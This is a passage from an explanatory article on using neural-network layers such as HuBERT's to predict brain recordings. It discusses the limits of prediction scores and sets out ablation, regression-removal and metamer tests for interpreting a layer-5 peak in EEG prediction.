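Defenders of the method can accept these limits and still find the scores useful. Researchers can reject a model that predicts brain responses worse than simple acoustic filters do. In Tuckute and colleagues' comparison, four of the nine engineering networks did worse than the filters. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) describes ranking models by their agreement with neural recordings as a first step towards confirming or rejecting them.

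The same paper tested whether the usual measures can identify the right network when one network takes the place of the brain. AlexNet, an image-recognition network, predicted real brain recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. Prediction scores may therefore already be close to the point where they can no longer distinguish a correct model from an incorrect one.

Even with more data, the model that predicts responses best may not be the one that generated them. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements about which of several objects was the odd one out. They then used each model in turn to simulate new judgements and checked whether that model predicted them best. It did less than 80% of the time, even with millions of simulated trials. The study used judgements rather than brain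 recordings, but it aligned the models to them with a linear transformation, as encoding studies do.

Another argument for the method is that networks are easy to experiment on. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) argues that researchers can disturb and change networks in ways that would be impossible in a person, much as biologists use other species to study questions about humans, while acknowledging that nobody built these systems to explain the brain. On this view, researchers can use a prediction score to decide where to look. For example, Li and colleagues found that the HuBERT layers that best predicted the STG also gave more weight to preceding phonemes and syllables. This suggests a hypothesis about the STG that researchers could test with new recordings.

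### What follows from a peak at layer 5?

Suppose that layer 5 of HuBERT predicts EEG better than the other layers, as in Alickovic and colleagues' experiment, and that this result holds in new listeners. An interpretability researcher can then conclude that layer 5 gives the best linear prediction of the EEG for this speech and this regression. If layer 5 also predicts the EEG better than the envelope features do, it contains relevant information that the regression could not get from those features. These results would not establish that layer 5 represents phonemes, that it corresponds to a stage of the auditory cortex, or that the network needs the information that predicts the EEG.

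Probing would show which properties can be read from layer 5, but not which of them predict the EEG. To test whether loudness does, the researcher could use a regression to remove it from every layer and then predict the EEG again. If the peak at layer 5 disappeared, loudness or something correlated with it would be the likely cause of the peak. If the peak remained, the result would be harder to interpret, because Schönmann and colleagues found that a regression can relearn dependencies after such a removal. Repeating the analysis with the sound in place of the EEG would show how much of the remaining score the stimulus alone could produce.

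To find out whether the network uses the information, a researcher has to change the network, which is called ablation. The researcher could find the directions in layer 5 that contribute most to the EEG prediction, replace the values along them with their average, and run the remaining layers. The next step would be to measure how much less accurately HuBERT predicts the labels of hidden frames, and compare that drop with the one from removing other directions with the same variance. A larger drop for the EEG-related directions would show that HuBERT relies on features that also predict the EEG, although the brain might use those features in a different way.

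Controlled stimuli can separate properties that occur together in ordinary speech. For instance, a researcher could combine the loudness pattern of one utterance with the content of another and test whether layer 5 predicts the brain's response to loudness, to content or to both.

Metamers, here two different sounds that produce the same features at layer 5, would allow an even stricter test. Any encoding model based on that layer has to predict the same EEG for both. A researcher could play each sound many times and average the responses to reduce noise. A reliable difference between the averages would show that the brain responds to something layer 5 leaves out. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, because scalp EEG can miss distinctions that the brain makes.
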